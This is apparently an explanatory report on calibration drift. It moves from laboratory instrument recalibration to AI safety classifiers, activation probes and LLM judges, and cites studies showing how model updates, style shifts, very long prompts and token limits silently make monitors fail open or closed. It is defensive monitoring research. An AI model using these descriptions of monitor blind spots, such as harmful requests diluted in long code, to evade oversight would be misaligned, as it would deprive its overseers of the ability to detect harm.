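Halving the permitted failures therefore cuts the interval by slightly more than half. Assuming a constant failure rate suits sudden, random faults, but gradual wear makes failures rare at first and more common later. The table compares a constant rate with one that rises in proportion to time since calibration. In both cases, 90% of instruments are still in tolerance at 12 months.

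| Target at the end of the interval | Constant failure rate | Rising failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 18.5 months | 14.9 months |
| 90% | 12 months | 12 months |
| 95% | 5.8 months | 8.4 months |
| 99% | 1.1 months | 3.7 months |

The interval depends more on the assumed curve as the target moves further from the observed 90%. At 99%, the interval under one assumption is more than three times as long as under the other, and records taken only at 12 months can't show which assumption is right. To find out, the laboratory has to calibrate some instruments earlier or later than that.

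The reliability target depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be. NIST sets 99% for any component that contributes more than 25% of a measurement's uncertainty, and 95% for one that contributes between 1% and 25%. *Cost Effective Calibration Intervals Using Weibull Analysis* reports that military standards formerly treated 95% as good practice, and suggests 85% might suit businesses willing to take more risk.

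These targets apply to the last day of the interval, so reliability is higher for most of it. *Techniques for Optimizing Calibration Intervals* puts average reliability at 94.7% when reliability on the last day is 90%. It also gives an example in which a stricter target gains little. The weapon systems being tested are 95% in tolerance, and the test equipment is ten times as accurate as the systems. Lowering the equipment's last-day reliability from 95% to 50% raises the rate of false acceptances only from 0.37% to 0.70%.

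Pooling needs a lot of data. If 18 of 20 instruments pass at 12 months, the observed pass rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence range for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. Assuming a constant failure rate, the calibration interval needed for a 95% pass rate could be anything from under two months to about four years. NASA accepts a pass rate as evidence that the risk of false acceptance is no more than 2% only if it is based on at least 20 calibrations. The required pass rate is 95% for 20 to 39 calibrations and falls to 92% for 70 or more.

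Pass rates can also mislead when an instrument measures several things. Laboratories usually fail the whole instrument if any property is out of tolerance, so one unstable property can shorten the recalibration interval for all of them. Castrup notes that this is especially wasteful if nobody uses the unstable property, and recommends keeping separate records for each property.

### What the calculations assume

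All these calculations rely on future drift resembling past drift. But drift can change, as it did in Argo's salinity sensors. An interval calculated from the early floats' low readings would not have accounted for the later fault that caused high ones.

Pooling data also requires comparable instruments. NASA accepts records only from instruments of the same manufacturer, model and specification that went through the same calibration procedure at the same interval. Even these instruments may not be comparable if they are used in different conditions, because an average interval for the model would then be too long for some and too short for others.

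Calibration requires a more accurate reference. That reference can also drift, so laboratories calibrate it against a more accurate one. For temperature, they can also use a natural fixed point, such as the melting point of ice, which does not drift. When nothing more accurate than the instrument is available, a comparison can show that two devices disagree but not which one is wrong.

### After an overload, a repair or a modification

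An interval based on gradual drift no longer applies once somebody has dropped, overloaded or altered the instrument. ILAC and OIML list severe use and transport among the risks to consider when choosing an interval, but they set no separate procedure for a damaged instrument. They are clearer that an adjusted instrument generally needs a new calibration, whatever the date on its label. The same reasoning applies to repairs and modifications that could affect the reading.

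When staff notice a problem with a balance, GMP 11 requires them to have it serviced immediately, before further use. Sensata requires its technicians to assess and repair any wear or damage before calibration. They document the damage and notify a supervisor or quality manager, so that somebody can reassess earlier inspection results. If the instrument still works, it makes sense to take an as-found reading before the repair, because nobody can tell afterwards how large the error was. The results in doubt are those since the last good check, which may be one day's work with a daily check standard, or a year's with only an annual calibration.

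A repair can also make the instrument's history less useful, because the old drift rate no longer applies if the drifting part was replaced. The cautious course is to treat the instrument as new and check it more often until it has a new drift record. For new liquid-in-glass thermometers, NIST recommends checking the ice point at least once a month for the first six months.

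## What does a model update do to a classifier that reads the model's activations?

An operator who replaces the language model under an activation probe may have to discard the probe's old drift record, much as a laboratory may after repairing an instrument. To measure the effect of the replacement, researchers run the same prompts through the old and new models while keeping the probe and its threshold fixed. Any change in the scores then comes from the model.

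### How a threshold can fail while the ranking survives

Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of them. An update then changes every score s to 0.5 + 1.1s. The same threshold now flags benign prompts whose old score was at least (2.326 − 0.5)/1.1 = 1.66, which is 4.8% of them. The AUROC stays the same because the update doesn't change how the prompts rank by score.

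This is the same straight line as in the drifting sensor, with an offset of 0.5 and a gain of 1.1. The offset alone would raise the false-positive rate to 3.4%, and the gain alone to 1.7%. A shift in the other direction makes the classifier miss more harmful prompts. The table assumes harmful prompts originally score 3 on average, also with a standard deviation of 1.

| Change to every score | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
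|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Multiply by 1.1, then add 0.5 | 4.8% | 91% | 0.98 |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.98 |

Model updates change the false positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. If the operator had aimed to flag 5% of benign prompts instead of 1%, the first update in the table would have raised the rate to 14.9%, which is about three times the target rather than almost five.

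An update can easily shift a linear probe's scores without changing how they rank prompts. The probe's score is w·x + b, where x is the activation vector, so if an update adds the same vector d to every prompt's activations, every score changes by w·d and the ranking stays the same. If d is perpendicular to w, the scores don't change either. The ranking can change only if the update moves some prompts further along w than others.

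### Simulated drift

The most alarming result comes from a simulated update. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took the last-token activations of two small Qwen models for 10,000 online comments and scaled each vector to length 1. They trained a linear classifier to detect toxic comments, then added random noise to the test vectors to imitate an update. When the noise reached 0.02 to 0.03, which they describe as a turn of about 1 degree, AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, the level of chance. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and it made 72% of its errors at above 80% confidence. They conclude that operators must retrain such classifiers after every update.

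The formula in the paper's appendix implies a much larger turn. It adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. The noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, and random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the original vector. It therefore turns a vector of length 1 by about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. The coordinates of such a vector are typically about 0.033 in size, so the noise is about 60% as large as they are.

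The figure of 1 degree does fit another type of drift in the paper, which moves every vector by 0.02 in one fixed direction. But this changes all of a linear classifier's scores by almost the same amount, so it should barely affect AUROC. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report near-chance AUROC at the largest setting of this drift too, which is hard to reconcile with the geometry.

They also conclude that tuning a model to follow instructions makes toxic comments harder to detect. But they compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion, so model size could explain the difference. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from their simulation, and list how large real drift usually is as an open question.

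### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan tested real updates to two open chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Four types of probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt. One detected harmful requests, one high-stakes situations and one personal information. The fourth, which Duan calls the refusal-compliance probe, used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe questions, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", share alarming words with unsafe ones.

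Duan trained each probe at six layers, on five random subsamples of the data, and then froze it. Some updates quantised the model, and others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each combination of model, probe, update, layer and subsample is one cell, and Duan completed 2,520 cells. A fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 counts as a large drop, and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 counts as unusable.

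| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantised model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the added weights into the original ones made almost no difference, so the damage came from what the model had learned, not from how Duan ran it. Duan's explanation for the gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is that engineers design quantisation to preserve a model's outputs, which also tends to preserve its activations, whereas fine-tuning is not meant to preserve outputs.

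The type of probe mattered almost as much as the type of update. Large drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. The personal-information probe started out weakest, with a median AUROC of 0.85, and some of the updates retrained how the models handled personal information. The refusal-compliance probe stayed fairly stable even when Duan fine-tuned the models on refusals, so retraining a behavior does not always disturb the probe most closely related to it.

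Most of the information the probes needed was still in the activations. In a sample of 42 cells, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The frozen probes had the wrong weights for the new activations, and a new threshold alone would not have fixed this. Duan also measured the share of harmful items each frozen probe caught at a false-positive rate of 1% on the updated model, which amounts to choosing a new threshold. For harmful requests, this share still fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

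The 2,520 cells are far from independent, because the main results rest on eight fine-tuning runs and seven quantised models, each measured many times with related probes. But a second team, Bakker and Louizos (2026), found a similar split in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They trained ordinary probes on XSTest and froze them while updating two Qwen2.5 models. The probes lost about 0.05 to 0.10 of AUROC after fine-tuning on refusals and 0.002 to 0.036 after quantisation. The fine-tuning losses are much larger than those of Duan's refusal-compliance probe, which used the same prompts, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

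### Large rotations with little loss

Base models, which have learned only to predict text, usually go through much heavier training before release as assistants. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes still work after this training. The study used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek had made the reasoning model by distillation, in this case fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its larger R1 model.

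Tsatsos trained each probe on the base model with XSTest and applied it unchanged to both successors. The "safety direction", which runs from the average activation of safe prompts to that of unsafe ones, turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUROC. Directions unrelated to safety, such as one based on whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by comparable amounts in the distilled models.

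A rotation may do little harm because the probe measures only one component of the activations. Suppose safe and unsafe prompts form two equal, round, normally distributed clouds. If the line between their centers turns by an angle θ away from the probe's direction, the separation the probe measures falls to cos θ times its original value. After a 30-degree turn, 87% of the separation remains.

In the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.930. The measured rotation of 35 degrees would reduce this to about 0.886 for a frozen probe. The frozen probe actually scored 0.897, slightly below its 0.908 on the base model. Across the distilled models, frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available to a new probe, more than expected from the angle. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that the probe ignores.

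In Tsatsos's preliminary data, the average cosine between a distilled model's activations and the base model's for the same prompt was between 0.79 and 0.96. This corresponds to turns of roughly 16 to 38 degrees, a range that includes the 31 degrees produced by simulated noise in Sahoo and colleagues' experiment. Training turned the vectors about as far as the noise did, but did not destroy the ranking. Training seems to move the activations of similar prompts in similar ways, whereas independent noise moves each prompt's activations at random and so mixes the two classes together.

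Some updates hardly change the activations. In the same preliminary run, models that had gone through only reinforcement learning had cosines of at least 0.9998, and the probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002.

The number of flags changed more than the ranking. OR-Bench includes 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign. At the default threshold of a 50% estimated chance of harm, the probe flagged 29% to 42% of them on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Tsatsos had not set this threshold to achieve a target rate, so these figures do not show how the rate would change if an operator had set the threshold to achieve 1%.

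### What happens at a frozen 1% threshold

Shire and Kim measured this for 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on a mix of harmful and benign prompts, using activations averaged over the tokens of the prompt. They chose the layer and set the threshold using only the old model. They tested two of the updates twice, with different datasets, which gave 18 results. Because a 1% threshold depends on a few high-scoring prompts, they redrew the benign prompts 1,000 times, each time using some to set the threshold and others to test it, and averaged the results.

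The classifier failed closed in 10 of the 18 cases and failed open in one. In the other seven, the false-positive rate stayed between half and double its old value. The table gives eight of the results.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts flagged, before → after | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base → chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | −0.006 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base → chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | +0.001 |
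| OLMo 2 7B, base → first chat-training stage | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | +0.003 |
| Llama 3 8B base → Llama 3.1 8B base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.000 |
| Llama 3 8B chat → Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | −0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base → chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | +0.004 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last chat-training stage | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.000 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | −0.004 |

The largest rise in the false alarm rate, for Mistral's base model, was from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is an average over the redraws, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates.) In traffic of 100,000 prompts with 100 harmful ones, the operator would catch 79 harmful prompts instead of 40, but false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to 15,100. In all ten cases that failed closed, the classifier caught more harmful prompts but also raised more false alarms.

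In the one case that failed open, detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5% when Mistral's chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, and none of the 18 changes in AUROC was larger than 0.0058. An operator who checked only AUROC would have seen almost no difference between this update and the one that doubled detection.

Shifting and stretching the old benign scores reproduces most of these changes. Shire and Kim rescaled those scores to have the mean and standard deviation of the new ones, then calculated the resulting false-positive rate. In the later part of the study, which covered nine updates at several layers, the calculated change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 57 of 63 cases. Adjusting only the mean came that close in 46. The full method was less reliable where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5. It was accurate to within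 the same factor in 17 of those 22 cases, compared with nine when only the mean was adjusted.

With a 5% target, the classifier failed closed in five cases instead of ten, and the same Mistral update still failed open. These results fit the arithmetic of the first example, but they don't make a looser threshold safe. A threshold set for a 1% target is noisy even before an update. Shire and Kim compared each frozen threshold's error with the old model's variation between redraws, for seven updates with one dataset. The error clearly exceeded that variation for two of the seven updates at a 1% target, and for six at 5%.

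The failures also occurred when a small neural network replaced the linear probe. In the first part of the study, the network failed closed in seven of the nine cases, and the linear probe failed in eight.

### Safety training and general training

Companies choose most of their training data for reasons unrelated to probes. To test whether the content of the data affects a probe, Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral 7B base model on three datasets with the same LoRA settings. Alpaca contains general instructions, while HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF are safety datasets. They tested the frozen probe after 25, 100 and 400 training steps.

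Safety training on PKU-SafeRLHF moved the threshold much further than training on Alpaca did. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate missed its target by a factor of about 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF and about 1.6 with Alpaca, taking a geometric average across layers. After 100 steps, the factors were 4.6 and 1.4. At the worst layer, 25 steps of PKU-SafeRLHF raised the rate to 21 times its target.

With all three datasets, the error was largest after only 25 steps of fine-tuning. Shire and Kim had predicted that it would grow with the number of steps, and they do not explain why it didn't. An operator therefore cannot assume that a short fine-tuning run is harmless.

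The direction of the shift in activations explains why two fine-tuned models can differ so much. At one layer, after 25 steps, Shire and Kim measured how far the average benign activation had moved, in units of each coordinate's standard deviation. It had moved 29 units for Alpaca and 51 for PKU-SafeRLHF, almost perpendicular to the probe in both cases. Multiplying each length by the cosine of its angle to the probe gives a shift along the probe of about 0.04 units away from the harmful side for Alpaca and about 2.1 units towards it for PKU-SafeRLHF. The full PKU-SafeRLHF shift was only about 2 degrees from perpendicular, but that was enough to move many benign prompts over the threshold.

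Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves the activations for benign prompts towards those the probe classifies as harmful. They tested only one model, with one training run per dataset. The HH-harmless result is less reliable because some of the training conversations contained prompts from the test set. PKU-SafeRLHF did not have this problem, so it is the cleaner comparison with Alpaca.

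### Why the studies seem to disagree

The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Tsatsos looked mainly at AUROC and found that probes survive an update, while Shire and Kim measured performance at a fixed threshold and found that probes fail. The same distinction limits Duan's reassuring result for quantisation, because the false-positive rate can rise while AUROC barely changes. In the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the false-positive rate tripled while AUROC changed by 0.0002. Shire and Kim also cite an anonymous study in which pruning, another way to compress a model, lowered a probe's flag rate at a fixed threshold.

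The studies' disagreement about AUROC itself is harder to resolve. After LoRA fine-tuning, AUROC fell by a median of 0.037 in Duan's study but only about 0.009 across Shire and Kim's nine runs. Tsatsos found little drop after much heavier training. The choice of tasks explains some of the difference, since the personal-information probe accounted for 360 of Duan's 768 large drops. But Duan's probe for harmful requests, the one most similar to Shire and Kim's, also had many large drops.

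Another possible reason is that the researchers counted different layers. Duan included all six layers for every probe, good or bad. Shire and Kim's main results use only the layer that had worked best on the old model. At other layers, they saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106.

Which tokens a probe reads may matter too. Duan's probes used only the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight and Shire and Kim over many more. When Shire and Kim repeated the second part of their study with only the last position, the largest change in AUROC grew from about 0.004 to 0.048. The probes failed open after three of the nine updates and closed after none, whereas with averaging they had failed open after one and closed after two. Shire and Kim also chose new layers for this test, so the token position may not be the only cause. Still, two probes for the same harm, on the same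 model, could fail in opposite directions after the same update.

Shire and Kim say they cannot use their data to separate the effects of the model, task, dataset and amount of training, and they do not explain why their results differ from Duan's.

### Which updates the evidence covers

Eight of the ten cases that failed closed came from turning a base model into a chat model. A company with a public assistant is more likely to replace one chat model with another. Shire and Kim tested eight updates of that kind. In six, the false-positive rate stayed between half and double its old value; of the other two, one failed closed and one failed open. An anonymous study they cite, on the OLMo 3 and Apertus models, also found that updates to models already trained for chat moved the threshold less than updates to base models.

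This may mean that ordinary version changes are milder, but Shire and Kim's study changed the prompt formatting along with the type of update, so formatting could explain some of the difference. In the first part of the study, both models received the bare prompt. In the second part, the chat models received it with the formatting their developers intended.

Formatting also complicates individual results. The doubled false-positive rate for the chat version of Llama 3.1 could come from its added system text, the new weights or both. Mistral's fail-open update kept the same format but changed settings that affect how the model represents word positions and how much earlier text it can attend to.

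All the models were open, and most had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Only Tsatsos used larger models, up to 32 billion, and that study did not test a threshold set for a target rate. The results show that a frozen threshold can fail in either direction after an ordinary release, but not how likely it is to fail in the much larger closed models behind the main commercial assistants.

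## What happens when a new model brings different text to the classifier?

An update to the underlying model can change the text that a text classifier receives, even though the classifier does not use the model's activations. The classifier's supplier can also replace the language model inside the classifier.

### A new writing style

Some journals and conferences screen submissions with detectors that estimate whether a language model wrote the text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested how well such detectors work as the models change. They took 4,000 abstracts published in PNAS between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT, and had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each one. The versions date from June 2023 to August 2026.

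The detectors were small language models fine-tuned on original and rewritten abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno set each threshold to flag 1% of the human-written abstracts in a separate pool. Most experiments used a random 5,000 abstracts from this pool, and the rest used all 30,925. A detector trained on one version's rewrites typically caught 99.9% of that version's other rewrites.

In practice, a new model's text usually arrives before anyone has examples to train on. To imitate this, Nakajima and Mizuno also trained detectors on only the same company's earlier versions. These detectors still caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor. But they caught only 26.6% for GPT-5, and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. Detectors trained on a single version gave equally uneven results on other versions:

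| Detector trained on | Tested on | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Llama 3.3 | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen3.8 | 86% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| Any of three GPT-5.6 versions | GPT-4 | 0.2% or less |

Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each word appeared in the rewrites from each pair of versions. The detectors generally caught fewer rewrites when the word frequencies differed more (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed more from their closest predecessors than any other version did.

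Checking the false-positive rate would not have revealed the problem. The benign items here are abstracts written by people, which a new model does not change, so the rate stays near 1% even when detection falls to 3.8%.

Covering every version at once did not fully solve the problem either. When an abstract was flagged if any of the 23 detectors flagged it, 11.9% of human-written abstracts were flagged. The figure would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or 21%, if the detectors' false alarms were independent, but they partly overlapped. A single detector trained on a mix of all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts, but it missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though the mix included some of them. Pangram, a commercial detector that the NeurIPS conference used in 2026, flagged just one of 5,000 human-written abstracts but missed 80% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

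These detectors identify authorship, not harm, so a change of style removes the evidence they depend on. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful in any style, so a harm classifier should be less affected by such a change. The timing of the failures is more likely to carry over to harm classifiers. Detection held up through most releases and collapsed at two, so a detector's age was a poor guide to whether it still worked. If a harm classifier reads outputs, its benign items also come from the new model, so its false-positive rate can change too.

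There is some evidence that a harm classifier's performance depends on which model wrote the text. Liu and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 60% on replies from Llama 2 and 91% on replies from Starling. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items flagged, so part of this gap may come from how many of the replies were harmful. For example, a classifier that flags 80% of harmful replies and 5% of benign ones has an F1 of 86% if half the replies are harmful, but 71% if a tenth are. If a model refuses more requests, fewer of its replies may be harmful, which can lower F1 even when neither error rate changes.

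*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety classifiers with human labels on replies from four open models under attack, and found their accuracy only slightly better than chance. The human labelers saw only replies that another automated judge had scored as harmful, so the test leaves out most of the easy cases. The result also combines the effects of different models, attacks and topics. Suppliers' own figures may not cover the newest models. For example, OpenAI ran its published evaluations of its moderation model in September 2024, so they do not cover more recent datasets or models.

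### A classifier trained on human text

The text changes more when a classifier trained on human writing has to monitor a language model. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a self-harm detector built at IBM. They trained it on Reddit posts, taking the harmful examples from a forum about suicide and the harmless ones from a forum for teenagers. On held-out posts, it flagged 96% of the harmful examples and 1.8% of the harmless ones.

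They then ran it on 20,000 prompts and replies from internal logs of language-model use. Five people had labeled every item, and Zhang and Ren kept only those on which all five agreed. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report, which imply that 89 of the 20,000 items concerned self-harm. The last two rows show the detectors they built as remedies.

| Detector | Self-harm items flagged, of 89 | Harmless items flagged, of 19,911 | Flags that were correct |
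|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on Reddit posts | 32 (36%) | 74 (0.4%) | 30% |
| Log items added as a third class | 83 (93%) | 18 (0.1%) | 82% |
| Log items in place of teenagers' posts | 85 (96%) | 28 (0.1%) | 75% |

The counts suggest that missed cases were a bigger problem than the false refusals that led Zhang and Ren to call such detectors almost unusable. Self-harm was rare in the logs, so even with its original error rates, the detector would have raised about 350 false alarms, and only a fifth of its flags would have been correct. It actually raised 74 false alarms, but its detection rate fell from 96% to 36%. Overall accuracy was still 99.35% because nearly all the items were harmless.

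One possible cause is that machine text differs from human text. To test this, Zhang and Ren had a small language model paraphrase the held-out Reddit posts. Detection fell from 96% to 70%, while the false-positive rate barely changed. An automatic measure rated more than 98% of the paraphrases as close in meaning to the originals. But one published paraphrase left out the writer's statement that they felt alone, so lost content may explain some of the drop.

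The other possible cause is that the logs cover many more topics than two Reddit forums. Zhang and Ren collected log items that the detector had wrongly flagged, and people checked them. They then trained one new detector with these items as a third, "neutral" class and another with them as its only harmless examples. Both caught more than 90% of the self-harm items in the logs. The reason is unclear, because adding only harmless examples might be expected mainly to reduce false alarms. The added examples came from the same logs as the benchmark, so the remedies may work less well on text from a new model.

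### Longer prompts and new kinds of input

A model's new abilities can change what users send it. Kramár and colleagues tested classifiers on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They made some prompts harmful by placing requests for help with cyberattacks before, after or partway through large amounts of code. Most of the classifiers were activation probes trained only on short prompts. The underlying model's weights stayed the same, so the classifiers' failures came from the change in input.

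| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Selected design, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
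| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The simplest probe failed because it averages over the whole prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 10 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 4.5, well above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it also missed most long attacks, probably because the small weights of hundreds of thousands of other tokens added up.

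Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. The linear probe that used the highest moving average caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result. A short harmful passage can then raise the score, while a single odd token has less effect. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but increased the training cost 22-fold.

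The new design still missed many attacks when the input changed in other ways, including 26% of those that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that a language model had disguised as part of a story. Classifiers that read text instead of activations can also fail on long prompts, as Flash-Lite did.

Other abilities produce kinds of text that were missing from the classifier's training data. Reasoning models, for example, write out intermediate steps before they answer, and *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports that moderation tools trained on questions and answers perform poorly on these steps. A new model may also handle audio. OpenAI's moderation model accepts text and images but does not classify audio, so an operator who adds a voice mode would have to transcribe the speech or use another classifier.

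### Replacing the model inside the classifier

The model behind a classifier can change even when the text it classifies does not. Operators who use a language model as a judge often limit the length of its replies to save money, but a limit that works for one model can stop another from returning a score. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked models to rate the risk of a prompt from 0 to 1 and to reply with only a number. A limit of 16 tokens is enough for a number, but reasoning models first use tokens on hidden reasoning. At that limit, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no valid score for any of 100 prompts. At 500 tokens, each scored at least 99 of the prompts, and among those it scored, every harmful prompt ranked above every harmless one.

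The failed replies were empty and came with no error message. Leong's program scored an empty reply as 1.0, the highest risk. Largely because of this, 12 of 31 models in an early test seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous, and Leong at first suspected that their training was the cause. A program that treated empty replies as safe would have let through every attack that received one.

Failures can be harder to notice at an intermediate token limit. With o3 as the judge, half of the simple harmless prompts received a score at a limit of 46 tokens, while harmful prompts with an attack string attached needed a limit of 117 to reach the same proportion. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve implies valid scores for more than 99% of the harmless prompts, but only 13% of the harmful ones received one. An operator who tested the new judge only on harmless prompts would have found almost nothing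 wrong. The harmful prompts also differed in length and wording, so something other than their harmfulness may have made o3 reason for longer.

A new release of a dedicated safety classifier can be better on average but worse for a particular operator. Liu and colleagues measured the calibration error of the first three Llama Guard releases (2023 and 2024). The average error on prompts fell from 28.5% to 22.9% and then 16.1%. But on a dataset compiled by OpenAI, one of the seven prompt datasets, it rose from 9.0% to 13.9%. The average error on replies also rose, from 22.7% to 24.0%.

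The categories of harm can change too. An early version of OpenAI's moderation model had seven categories. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists 13 for the current model, including new ones for harassment and illicit activity. A rule that flags text scoring above 0.4 for hate may miss abuse that now scores mainly as harassment. If the operator instead flags a high score in any category, each new category adds a chance of a false alarm, as each of the 23 authorship detectors did.

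If a new judge learned a different standard of safety in training from the old one, the two may disagree even when given the same written policy. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with the one they had learned in training.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how scores change when one judge replaces another. Their judges rated machine-learning research proposals, not harm, but the procedure is the same, with the prompt and items held fixed while the judge changes. They tested three replacements within model families, partly to check the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than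 Gemma 3 on a small constructed set, but the difference was unclear on a larger sample.

The third replacement, Mistral-Small 3.2, was worse. It gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone reading only the comments might not have noticed the problem.

Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of failure, each with its own remedy. If all scores have shifted, as with a sensor's offset, the operator can correct the scale. If the order of the items has changed, no correction to the old scores can reproduce the new ones, so the operator has to score the items again. If nearly every item gets the same score, the operator should not use the new judge for that task. Rewording the prompt restored only part of the spread in Mistral's scores. But the same version could still tell good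 work from bad on 48 code-review items, so a judge's success on one task does not show that it will work on another.

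## Which checks reveal that a classifier has lost its calibration?

Most of the failures described so far produce no error message, so operators have to look for them. The easiest checks use only the classifier's scores on live traffic. Others require running stored benign prompts through the new model, and the most informative also need labeled harmful prompts.

### Live scores

The simplest live check is the flag rate, but a jump on release day could come from either the classifier or its users.

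Operators can also watch for a drop in the classifier's average confidence, but this check can miss serious failures. In Sahoo and colleagues' simulation, average confidence stayed high although accuracy on a balanced test set fell to 51.7%, barely better than guessing. When the classifier reported 90% confidence, it was right only 56% of the time. Confidence depends only on how far the log-odds are from zero, so an update can reverse many verdicts without lowering average confidence. For example, if an update changes a log-odds of 2 to −2, the verdict changes from "toxic" to "harmless" but confidence stays at 88%.

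Leong monitored the whole distribution of scores. Leong's detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set from the start of the stream, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 0.1, the gap at that point is 0.3. Leong set the alarm limit using 50 streams of harmless prompts.

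The test covered four text classifiers and 800 streams, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. In 86.8% of cases, the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change set off no alarm. All 800 streams set off the alarm, so every failure was a false alarm rather than a missed change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. It varied by classifier and type of change, from 24 prompts for one small classifier on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard 3 on harmful prompts rewritten in Singlish.

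The detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from five sources instead of one. Resetting the limit on a representative sample of this mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The detector therefore needs its own calibration, just as a laboratory's "black box" does.

Small changes are also hard to detect this way. In a simulation, the KS detector reached an 80% detection rate only when at least 20% of the traffic had changed. CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% of the traffic to change, but took about 930 prompts to raise the alarm. Whether CUSUM would work on real traffic is unclear. Its false-alarm rate approached 100% in one run on mixed traffic but hardly changed in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two results.

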